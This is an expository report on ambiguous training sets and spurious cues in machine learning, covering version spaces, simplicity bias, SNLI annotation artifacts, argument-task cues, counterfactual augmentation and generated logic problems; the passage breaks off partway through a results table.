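# Ambiguous training examples and spurious rules in instruction and reasoning datasets

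## How one set of labels can fit several rules

In supervised machine learning, a program receives examples, each with an input and a label, and searches for a rule that produces the labels from the inputs. Developers then apply the rule to new inputs. A training set is ambiguous when more than one rule reproduces all or nearly all of its labels. A model trained on such a set can learn a rule its developers never wanted and still make no mistakes on the training data. The problem affects small classifiers as well as the datasets used to train large language models to follow instructions and reason.

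Suppose a team wants a classifier to tell program code from ordinary prose. It gathers several thousand passages of each, but by accident all the code is in Spanish (the comments, variable names and on-screen messages) and all the prose is in English. The rules "code or prose" and "Spanish or English" both fit every label, so nobody could tell from the passages and labels alone which rule the team intended.

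The intended rule is the one the makers want the model to learn, here "code or prose". A rival rule is another rule that gives the same labels on all or nearly all of the training examples, here "Spanish or English". Language is a surface feature, a property of the text that can be identified without doing the task, such as a word, a format, a length or a sentence pattern. In this dataset it is also a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in the task itself. Length, for example, is a surface feature of any text, but it is a spurious cue only where long passages tend to have one label and short ones the other. The team has no separating examples, which are examples that the two rules label differently. A passage of English code would be one, since the intended rule gives "code" and the rival gives "prose".

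Whether a cue is spurious depends on what someone wants the model to learn. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it is between the target and an input feature that people have not named as relevant to the task. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious under this definition. If the team had wanted a language detector, it could have used the same files, and the presence of code would have been the spurious cue.

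Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how people collect data. Water birds, for example, spend more time on water, so photographs of them tend to show water. The team's problem is of the second kind, because programming has no inherent connection to Spanish, and a different collection method would have avoided it.

Most research on the subject is called shortcut learning. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) is a recent survey of the field. The title refers to a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. Hans could not answer when he could not see a human face, so that condition served as a separating example. Much of the literature concerns images, where a classifier may recognise cows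 by the grass they stand on.

### Full agreement, partial agreement and narrow data

In the Spanish code dataset, the cue agrees with the label in every example, which makes this kind of ambiguity the hardest to resolve using the data alone.

More often, the cue agrees with the label in most examples but not all. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 passages follow the pattern. The language rule now gets 95 percent of the labels right, so a learner that must fit every label cannot rely on language alone. It can still fit them all by using language for the 950 and memorising the other 50. Steinmann and colleagues note that models with far more adjustable parameters than the data require are prone to this and may never learn the relevant feature well.

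A cue that agrees imperfectly can also carry real information. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the example of a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a predictor has to use the ink to get the best possible score. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, where the relevant features are enough for a top score but the training data do not single out the rule that uses them. The Spanish code case is underspecified because the classifier could ignore the language without lowering its score.

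Data can also be ambiguous because they cover only a narrow part of the task, even if no irrelevant feature marks the correct answers. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) call this "distributional narrowness", and call an irrelevant mark on the correct answers "feature ambiguity". For one training set, they altered arithmetic word problems so that every correct answer lay between 1 and 5. The rule "work out the answer, and give 5 if it comes to more than 5" fits every example as well as plain arithmetic does, because the two rules differ only on problems whose correct answer is above 5, and the training set has none.

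### Counting the rules that fit

Two binary features, language and kind of text, allow four types of passage, and the team has seen two of them. A rule that fits the data must label Spanish code "code" and English prose "prose". It can give either label to each of the other two types, English code and Spanish prose, so four rules fit the data.

| Rule | Label for Spanish prose | Label for English code |
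|---|---|---|
| Code or prose (intended) | prose | code |
| Spanish or English | code | prose |
| "Code" only if the passage is both Spanish and code | prose | prose |
| "Code" if the passage is either Spanish or code | code | code |

One passage of English code labeled "code" eliminates the second and third rules. The fourth remains until the data includes a passage of Spanish prose, so a single counterexample is not enough to eliminate all the wrong rules, even in a case this simple.

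A third feature would coincide with the other two if all the Spanish code passages were long and all the English prose passages were short. Three binary features make 2^3 = 8 possible inputs, but the training set would still contain only 2 of them. Each of the 6 unseen inputs could take either label, so 2^6 = 64 Boolean rules would fit the data perfectly. With four coinciding features the number is 2^14 = 16,384, and with five it is 2^30, a little over a billion. The standard name for this set of rules is the version space, which lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison define as all the rules under consideration that are consistent with every training example.

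Labeling one example of a new type of input halves the version space. For instance, a short passage of English code labeled "code" reduces the 64 rules to 32. This count gives every rule equal weight, but only three of the 64 depend on a single feature (language, kind or length), and the passage eliminates two of those three. Besides the intended rule, the 31 that remain are combinations such as "code, unless the passage is long and English", which matter only if the learner is likely to adopt them.

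### How quickly random examples remove a rival

Real training sets usually contain some examples that separate the intended rule from a rival. Let d be the probability that the two rules disagree on an input drawn at random from the data source. One random example fails to rule out the rival with probability 1 − d, and n independent examples all fail to rule it out with probability (1 − d)^n.

Take 1,000 rivals, each with d = 0.1. After 24 examples the expected number of survivors is 1,000 × 0.9^24, or about 80. After 48 it is about 6, and after 94 it is 0.05, which means that the chance of even one survivor is at most 5 percent. Rivals that disagree less often last much longer:

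| Disagreement d | Expected survivors of 1,000 after 24 examples | After 48 | After 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 786 | 617 | 389 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Reducing the expected number of remaining rivals to 0.05 takes 986 examples when d = 0.01, roughly ten times the 94 needed when d = 0.1. The initial number of rivals matters less. With a million rivals at d = 0.1, it takes 160 examples instead of 94.

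This is the core of a standard theorem in learning theory. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* derives it the same way in its section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*. A rule counts as bad if its error exceeds ε, and the survival probabilities of all the bad rules must sum to at most δ. It follows that (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) examples suffice, where |H| is the number of rules under consideration. With ε = 0.1, |H| = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 100 examples, slightly more than 94 because the proof replaces (1 − ε)^n with the slightly larger e^(−εn).

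The theorem assumes, as the textbook states explicitly, that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. The value of d also depends on that distribution. In the Spanish code team's source, language and kind are perfectly correlated, so d = 0 for the language rule, and its chance of fitting all n examples is 1^n = 1 for any n. More passages from that source would never rule it out. If all four sorts of passage were equally common instead, the language rule would be wrong half the time, and ten passages would reveal at least one error with probability 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9 percent.

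### Why the usual test does not help

Developers normally hold out a random part of the collection before training and measure the model's accuracy on it afterwards. This detects a model that has only memorised its training passages, but not one that has learned the language rule, because the held-out part also consists of Spanish code and English prose. All 64 rules of the three-feature example would score 100 percent. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees low error only on further inputs from the same source.

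D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models on the same data by the same procedure, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which fixes the starting values and the order of the data. The models scored about equally on held-out data but differed from one another on stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. A mismatch between training and use alone would have degraded all the models in about the same way, so the differences among them are good evidence that the training data did not determine which rule a model learned.

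One sort of stress test is a shifted test set, in which a correlation present in training is absent or reversed. For the code classifier, this would be English code and Spanish prose. Another is to change one property of an input and see whether the output changes. For example, one could translate the comments and variable names of a Spanish program into English. Both tests work well, but somebody first has to suspect that the classifier relies on language, and a dataset of real text has thousands of properties it could rely on.

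### What decides between rules that fit equally well

When several rules fit the training examples equally well, which one a model learns depends on what learning theorists call its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favour one pattern over another. Every learner needs one. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford point out that a program can fit any training set by listing the inputs it has seen with their labels and answering 0 to everything else, which nobody would count as learning. Without some restriction or preference, a learner would also need an impractical number of examples. By the textbook's formula, a learner that considers only conjunctions of 30 binary variables needs about 752 examples to be 99 percent sure of an error below 5 percent. A learner that considers every Boolean rule on those variables needs almost 15 billion, more than ten times the number of possible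 inputs.

The usual account of the bias in neural networks is that they favour simple rules. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a formula. Imagine that the learner must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible and must also transmit the rule it uses to compress them. The total cost of a rule is then

cost = (bits to describe the rule) + N × (excess bits per label),

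where N is the number of training examples and the excess measures how far the rule's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Suppose the intended rule takes 2,000 bits more to describe than a cue does, but saves 0.2 bits per label. The cue is cheaper up to 10,000 examples and the intended rule is cheaper from then on. If the cue agrees with the label more closely and the saving shrinks to 0.02 bits, the changeover moves to 100,000 examples. If both rules fit perfectly, the second term is zero for both at every N, and the one that is shorter to describe wins for good.

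More data therefore helps against an imperfect cue but not a perfect one, which agrees with the survival calculation. The formula also implies that enough data can make a complicated cue worth learning even if it improves the fit only slightly, in which case a smaller dataset would have protected the model. Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the networks switched features about where the theory predicted. This is encouraging for the theory, but the test is very different from a language model reading instructions.

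There is no agreed definition of "simple" for a network. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists candidates including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters a model needs, and the length of the shortest program that computes the rule. Paren follows earlier work in using two other notions, a feature's predictivity (the fraction of examples on which it matches the label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract and use it). When several features are equally predictive, as language and kind are in the team's data, the model will probably rely most on the most available one.

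Availability depends on the network as well as on the feature. Paren trained two architectures on artificial features, where the label depends on whether a hidden half of a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The experimenter can make a feature harder by lengthening the string. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, coped better with noisy features but struggled with hard ones, while simpler feed-forward networks showed the opposite pattern. The two models also differed in size, learning rate and regularisation, so the architecture may not explain the whole gap, but one dataset can clearly lead two learners to different features.

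Even a single model can switch between rules during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models a prompt with three solved sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, followed by the question 68 − 60. "Do the sum" and "add one to the previous answer" both fit the solved sums, but they give 8 and 4 for the last question. On tests of this kind, the open model OLMo3-32B was right 81 percent of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (word fragments), 0 percent of the time at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent at 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks stayed steady throughout pre-training. Unlike training examples, the examples in these prompts do not change the model's weights. But the ambiguity was the same each time, so the swing must have come from the model.

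The Spanish code team therefore can't know the outcome until somebody measures it. Language models trained on such passages do tend to learn the language, but neither the labels nor a general appeal to simplicity guarantees this.

### Three ways of training a language model

A classifier is trained on one label per input, while language models learn from several kinds of feedback. Each kind can fit more than one rule, but the source of the ambiguity differs.

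Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on prompts paired with desired responses. The response serves as the label, and the model learns to produce similar ones. Rival rules here often differ in when they call for a certain kind of response. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, observe that such data show that a behaviour should occur but seldom specify all the situations in which it should. If every prompt about poisons in a dataset is a request for help with a murder, then "refuse to help with murder" and "refuse to discuss poisons" fit the refusals equally well.

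Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. In the older form, developers first fit a separate reward model to human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gives. Direct preference optimization (DPO), now a common method, skips the reward model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains. The label is the choice between the two responses, so any property that regularly accompanies the better one provides another rule that fits the labels. For example, if the better answers are also longer, choosing the correct answer and choosing the longer one give the same labels.

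In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own responses instead of learning from ones written in advance, and a program called the verifier checks each answer to decide whether it earns the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes RLVR as the newest type of post-training, suited to domains where a program can check the answer. Developers increasingly combine it with other post-training methods, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026). *WildTrace* (2026) describes a widely used version in which the model samples a group of responses to each question, and the algorithm rates each response by comparing its reward with those of the rest of the group. If one response solves the problem, another reaches an acceptable answer by a trick, and the verifier passes both, they get the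 same reward and rating, so the training signal does not favour the solution over the trick.

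## Human-written inference questions that can be answered from half the input

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or possibly either (neutral), assuming that another sentence, the premise, is true. For example, "two dogs are running through a field" entails "there are animals outdoors". That hypothesis has no label by itself, because it is true of some scenes and false of others.

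*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the field's first very large dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones that were definitely true, possibly true and definitely false, respectively. For a caption about dogs, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch", in the same order.

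So workers got the label first and then invented a sentence to fit it. People who do this hundreds of times develop habits, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) identified several from word counts. To write a true caption, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a caption that might be true, they added a purpose or a detail that the original left open. For a false one, they negated something or described someone as sleeping, which rules out nearly any other activity. Mentioning a cat is also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The example in the instructions mentions animals, the outdoors and a purpose, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that it primed the workers.

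To check their labels, Bowman and colleagues had four more workers judge each of about 57,000 pairs, and at least three of the five people agreed on 98 percent of them. This could not have revealed the habits, because a collection can be skewed as a whole even when every pair in it is correct.

A recount in December 2025 shows how lopsided it is. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, listed the two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses that best predict each label. Some of them are:

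| Phrase in the hypothesis | Occurrences | Usual label | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 1,784 | contradiction | 100% |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | contradiction | 86% |
| a human | 1,236 | entailment | 93% |
| is outside | 4,652 | entailment | 79% |
| tall human | 587 | neutral | 100% |
| for his | 1,764 | neutral | 83% |

For "nobody is", the training data contain no separating example at all. Most of the other cues agree with the label only partly.

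### How much the hypothesis gives away

A partial-input test trains or tests a model on only part of each example to measure how well that part predicts the label. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model, on full SNLI premise-hypothesis pairs and got 89.4 percent of the validation pairs right. The same model trained on hypotheses alone got 61.6 percent, while always guessing one class gets 33.3 percent. The correct label depends on the premise, so the 28 points above guessing must come from cues in the hypotheses.

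Hypothesis-only accuracy depends on the model as well as the data. Gururangan and colleagues, who published the test on SNLI in 2018, got 67 percent with a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, and larger language models have since reached about 70 percent. Any one result is therefore a lower bound on how well the labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone.

Replacing the workers with a language model doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) took a classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses and applied it to hypotheses by GPT-4. It scored 88 percent there, against 72 percent on SNLI itself, so GPT-4 seems to have much the same habits as the workers, only more regular. (Cues can also arise with no writer at all, as in the generated logic problems of the next section.)

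### Counting cues in an argument test

The best-known case of cues explaining a model's score came a year after the SNLI finding, on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. The model has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The warrant "other search engines don't redirect to Google" makes the reason support the claim, while "all other search engines redirect to Google" makes it support the opposite.

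BERT, a language model from 2018, got 77 percent in its best run, when untrained people averaged about 80. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, thought this was too good for a model that had seen 1,210 training examples and knew little about search engines or monopolies. They looked at the items BERT found easy, and noticed that the word "not" kept turning up. To measure how useful such a word is, they defined three quantities:

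- The applicability of a cue is the number of items in which it appears in one warrant but not in the other.
- Its productivity is the share of those applicable items in which the warrant with the cue is the correct one.
- Its coverage is the number of applicable items divided by the number of all items.

Here is an invented set of eight items, with warrants A and B and the cue "not":

| Item | "Not" appears in | Correct warrant | Cue points to the correct warrant |
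|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | yes |
| 2 | B | B | yes |
| 3 | A | A | yes |
| 4 | B | B | yes |
| 5 | A | B | no |
| 6 | B | A | no |
| 7 | both | A | does not apply |
| 8 | neither | B | does not apply |

The applicability is 6, the productivity 4/6 = 0.67 and the coverage 6/8 = 0.75. A program that picks the warrant with "not" and guesses at random on items 7 and 8 would get 62.5 percent right on average (0.75 × 4/6 + 0.25 × 0.5). With two options, a cue is worth using if its productivity exceeds 0.5.

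In the real dataset "not" had a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64, and the same calculation gives 57 percent. In the test portion its productivity was only 0.52, which makes it nearly useless there. "Not" therefore can't explain BERT's 77 percent by itself. Niven and Kao found many weaker cues, such as "is", "do" and "are", and BERT was evidently able to combine them. Trained on the warrants alone, it reached 71 percent in its best run. Adding the reasons raised this by 4 points and adding the claims raised it by 2, and Niven and Kao add these figures together to account for the full 77 percent. That addition is unreliable because it uses only the best runs. On average BERT did worse with reasons and warrants (60 percent) than with warrants alone (66 percent).

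Their other experiment is much stronger. The alternative warrant always supports the opposite claim, so they could copy each item, negate the claim and switch the correct answer without changing either warrant. In the invented set this gives 16 items. The cue "not" is applicable in 12 of them and now points to the correct warrant in 6, so its coverage is still 0.75 but its productivity has fallen to 0.5. The same happens to every other cue in the warrants. A model that uses only the warrants gives the same answer to an item and its copy, so it is right on exactly one of them. BERT, trained on the original arguments, scored 53 percent at best on the balanced test set and 50 percent on average.

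Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension, which seems right for this model trained on these 1,210 examples. The result is weaker evidence of what BERT could have learned from better examples. When they also added negated copies to the training data, BERT beat chance, although they attribute this to cues that span claims and warrants.

### A statistical test for single words

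Productivity and coverage describe how useful a cue is, but with thousands of words in a dataset some will lean towards a label by luck. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, supply a test for this. Let n be the number of items containing a word, p the share of them with a certain label, and p0 the share one would expect if the word carried no information. Then

z = (p − p0) / sqrt(p0(1 − p0)/n).

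Suppose a word appears in 400 SNLI items and 45 percent of these are contradictions, against an expected 33.3 percent. The standard error is sqrt(0.333 × 0.667/400) = 0.0236, so z is 0.1167/0.0236, or about 4.95. For a single word chosen in advance, any z above 2.33 would be significant at the 1 percent level. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and about 280 of them would pass that threshold by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1 percent by 28,000, which raises the threshold to about 4.96, just above the z in this example. With 420 items at the same 45 percent, z would be 5.07 and the word would count as an artifact.

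The more common a word is, the weaker its association with one label needs to be for the test to flag it. A word in 100 items needs about 57 percent of them to have the same label, while a word in 40,000 needs only 34.5 percent. The test therefore flags a great many ordinary words. Applied to Román Jaimes's phrase counts, the formula gives a z of about 18 for "the man", which goes with contradiction in 38 percent of its 31,938 occurrences, although hardly anyone would have expected that phrase to reveal the label.

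Weak leanings like these seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues trained ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, on SNLI and gave it single words as input. Words with a high z for entailment raised its probability of answering "entailment" by 14.7 points compared with low-z words, and the difference for contradiction was 12.5 points. One-word inputs are very unusual, as they acknowledge, so the effect within real sentences may be different.

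As with the Spanish code, more data from the same source doesn't help, and Gardner and colleagues calculate how much bias remains. If positive and negative labels are equally common, and a writer throws away a fraction r of the negative examples containing "amazing" and starts again, the share of positive examples among those with "amazing" becomes 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.2, that is 55.6 percent regardless of the dataset's size, though the bias is easier to detect in a larger dataset.

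### Is every single-word correlation an artifact?

The value of p0 in the formula rests on a strong assumption that no word on its own should predict the label at all in a proper dataset. Gardner and colleagues defend this assumption for any task meant to test language understanding. English speakers know that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so they wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. The meaning depends on how the words combine, so a model that gains from the word alone has learned about reviewers' habits instead of about language. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful to a company that only wants to sort reviews, but they object to counting it as understanding.

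Eisenstein (2022) replied with a counterexample in *Informativeness and Invariance*. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive sentiment in a collection of reviews. The two correlations have the same status under Gardner's criterion. But changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses the sentiment. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the ordinary sense, and it is also more likely to disappear in a new set of reviews.

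Eisenstein then shows how strict Gardner's criterion is. If reviewers negate one sentence in ten, whatever their opinion, nine in ten sentences containing "delicious" will be positive, even without any bias in the collection. Half of all sentences would have to be negated to make both "delicious" and "not" uninformative. Even then, deleting "not" from a sentence would reverse its sentiment. So a word's correlation with the label doesn't show whether changing the word would change the label. Eisenstein concludes that counts can only identify possible spurious correlations, and that someone who knows the task has to decide which ones matter.

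That advice is harder to apply to SNLI than to the pizza example. Negating a hypothesis often changes its label, so a model that ignored "not" and "nobody" would do worse at the task. Eisenstein concedes that neither criterion gives a reason to treat "not" differently from "delicious". According to *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), features like these, which the label depends on but which correlate with it too strongly, are the more common kind in language tasks. The makers of an NLI dataset want a model that reads "nobody" together with the premise.

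Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) raise a different objection in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. They take a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labeled negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set is perfectly balanced by Gardner's standard. A model can still label every phrase correctly by memorising the pairs, and will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would mean adding each phrase again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. More generally, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky don't know whether an intermediate level of balancing would remove the cues and still leave the task learnable.

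They also doubt that it is desirable, because much of what people say relies on defaults, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, and a model that had unlearned every default would be a poor reader. They would rather train models to abstain or ask when the context is insufficient. They also point to practical problems with filtering out examples that an existing model answers easily. Early models scored 47 percent on HellaSWAG, a dataset filtered this way, but a stronger model scored 93 percent within a year or two. Filtering can also introduce new cues. As Gururangan and colleagues had pointed out, removing all the SNLI contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a sign that the answer is *not* contradiction.

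On this evidence, I think the critics are right that balancing can't be a general cure, but it can still be worth doing. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that earlier researchers had selected because its examples were ambiguous to a model. Models trained on this subset had generalised better, and it contained far fewer lopsided words than a random sample of the same size. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that balancing removes some cues and often helps.

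### What a partial-input score cannot settle

A model that sees only hypotheses can learn only from cues within them. Its score doesn't show whether a model that sees both sentences relies on the same cues, because that model can also learn from how the premise and hypothesis relate.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. RoBERTa scored 70 percent on SNLI with the hypothesis alone and 91 percent with both sentences. They picked examples that could be solved from simple cues, then rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field but follows from the edited premise, which moves the girl and the ox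 to the Sahara. The full model mostly used the premise. On 300 such SNLI examples, it was right between 76 and 90 percent of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42 percent of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment.

The pairs that Román Jaimes built in 2025 allow a similar estimate for hypotheses chosen because they contain the strongest cues. Each of 468 hypotheses appears with its original premise and with a rewritten one that changes the label. A model that sees only the hypothesis must give the same answer both times, so the hypothesis-only model got both right in none of the pairs. The ordinary model got both right in 63.5 percent of pairs, which required using the premise. Its accuracy on single items was 81.6 percent, so nearly all the failed pairs contained exactly one mistake. Relying on the hypothesis alone in those pairs would produce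 this pattern, but other errors could too. Reliance on cues therefore explains at most about a third of all the pairs.

Replacing the premise with one taken at random from another example takes less work, because nothing has to be rewritten. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) uses this check. The two sentences are then unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". Across ten datasets, how often models failed to switch depended mainly on the dataset, and some models did not rely on cues that a partial-input test had found. GPT-3 became more accurate but less attentive as the number of solved examples in its prompt grew, so accuracy is a poor guide to attentiveness. The multiple-choice questions discussed later in this report are another case in which models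 do not use detectable cues.

A low partial-input score is just as easy to misread. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with a modified version of SNLI. They add one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that A with B means entailment, A with D means neutral and A with F means contradiction, and similarly for premises marked C or E. Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so neither predicts the label by itself. The two together determine it, so a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding the sentences.

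Real data contain milder versions of this problem. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, which looks useless to a person. Accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 percent, so the model solved 15 percent of the examples it could not solve from the hypothesis alone. One of these had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera". In the training captions, children near a camera are usually smiling.

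Researchers still draw the inference that Feng and colleagues warned against. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores between 21 and 29 percent, below the 33.3 percent expected from random guessing, and concludes that models need to reason over both sentences. The scores are good evidence that the hypotheses contain no obvious cues, but models might still be able to answer from some superficial match between premise and hypothesis.

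### Adding examples that break the cue

If "nobody is" always appears with the label "contradiction" in the training data, an obvious remedy is to add examples where it doesn't. One way to make such a separating example is to copy an existing example and edit it slightly so that the correct label changes. The edited copy is called a counterfactual example.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether such examples are more useful than ordinary ones. They trained RoBERTa on 1,700 SNLI examples plus workers' edited versions of them, 8,300 examples in total, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. The model trained on the edited set did no better on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with text from many more genres. It did better than a model trained on the 1,700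 originals alone, but almost any additional data would have helped. Small edits also repeat most of the original sentence, and the edited set had only about 70 percent as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one.

On one test, the model trained with edited examples did worse than the model trained on the 1,700 originals. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the answer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the workers had again used "not" when asked to turn something into a contradiction.

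Gardner and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Under some strong assumptions, edits remove a word's bias if they change the label about half the time. When experts edited yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, the edits changed the label 43 percent of the time for the typical word, and the bias almost vanished. When experts edited film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals.

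Román Jaimes avoided the problem another way. He kept the hypothesis unchanged and had a language model rewrite only the premise, so "Nobody is" appears equally often with the old label and a new one, whatever words the rewriting adds to the premise. After further training on about 29,000 examples, half originals and half rewrites, the model got both answers right on 81.0 percent of pairs, up from 63.5 percent. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4 to 84.1 percent, but mixing in an equal amount of fresh SNLI data in each training round kept it at 88.4 percent with no loss on the pairs. The method improved results on the cues he targeted, but the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, and he did not test the model on another dataset, where Huang and colleagues had found no benefit.

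Later results are similarly mixed. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), counterfactuals written by language models made NLI models less robust in English, but adding them in several languages helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The quality of the edits also matters. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which studies opinions about particular features of a product or service, carefully checked edits raised accuracy on counterfactual pairs from 62.8 to 74.6 percent and ordinary accuracy from 87.2 to 88.4 percent. Edits that merely swapped words from a list raised accuracy on counterfactual pairs to only 64.1 percent and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy.

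## Generated logic problems whose labels follow from counts

The cues in SNLI came from the habits of people who were asked to write its sentences, but examples written and labeled by a program can contain cues too. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used program-generated logic problems that a short algorithm can solve without error. In these problems, the number of rules correlates with whether a given statement follows from them.

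### A problem and its solution

Each problem in their dataset, SimpleLogic, describes a person called Alice. The facts are adjectives that are true of her. A rule has one to three adjectives as premises and another as its conclusion, and the conclusion is true of Alice if all the premises are. The query is a single adjective, labeled True if the facts and rules prove it and False if they don't. The adjectives' ordinary meanings don't matter, so Alice can be both happy and sad.

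Here is a small invented problem:

- Facts: kind, tall.
- Rules: If kind, then calm. If calm and tall, then happy. If happy, then proud. If rich, then famous.
- Query: proud.

The standard way to solve it is forward chaining. In each round, the solver finds the rules whose premises are all known and adds their conclusions to the known adjectives. It stops when the query appears or when a round adds nothing new. Round 1 adds "calm", round 2 adds "happy" and round 3 adds "proud", so the label is True and the reasoning depth is 3. If the query were "famous", the label would be False, because "rich" can't be proved. For a False query, the depth is how far back one has to trace the possible proofs before they all fail. SimpleLogic problems have 5 to 30 adjectives, up to 120 rules and depths from 0 to 6.

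### Two ways to generate the problems

Zhang and colleagues generated problems with two methods, either of which can produce any problem in the space. Picking uniformly from all possible problems would be useless, because more than 99.99 percent of them have exactly 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

Rule-priority sampling starts with the rules and finds the label last:

1. Choose how many adjectives, facts and rules the problem will have, and pick the adjectives.
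2. For each rule, pick one to three premises and a different adjective as the conclusion, all at random.
3. Pick the facts and the query at random.
4. Run forward chaining to get the label.

Label-priority sampling starts with the labels and looks for rules that agree with them:

1. Choose the adjectives and the number of rules, and arrange the adjectives in layers.
2. Mark each adjective true or false at random.
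3. For each adjective above the first layer, add a rule that derives it from one to three adjectives in the layer below that have the same mark.
4. Add random rules until there are enough, but skip any that would derive a false adjective from premises that are all true.
5. Use the true adjectives in the first layer as the facts, and pick a query, which already has its label.

Step 3 gives every true adjective a proof, and step 4 keeps the false ones unprovable. Step 3 also gives most false adjectives a rule, but that rule's premises are false too, so it proves nothing. The intended rule for labeling problems is the same under both methods, so a model that learned it would do equally well on problems from either.

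### What BERT learned

Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method, 80,000 at each of the seven depths. They trained BERT-base, the 12-layer version of the model from the previous section, to answer True or False. The table shows its accuracy in percent. The last row uses a third test set, generated by a version of label-priority sampling altered to give statements more alternative proofs.

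| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
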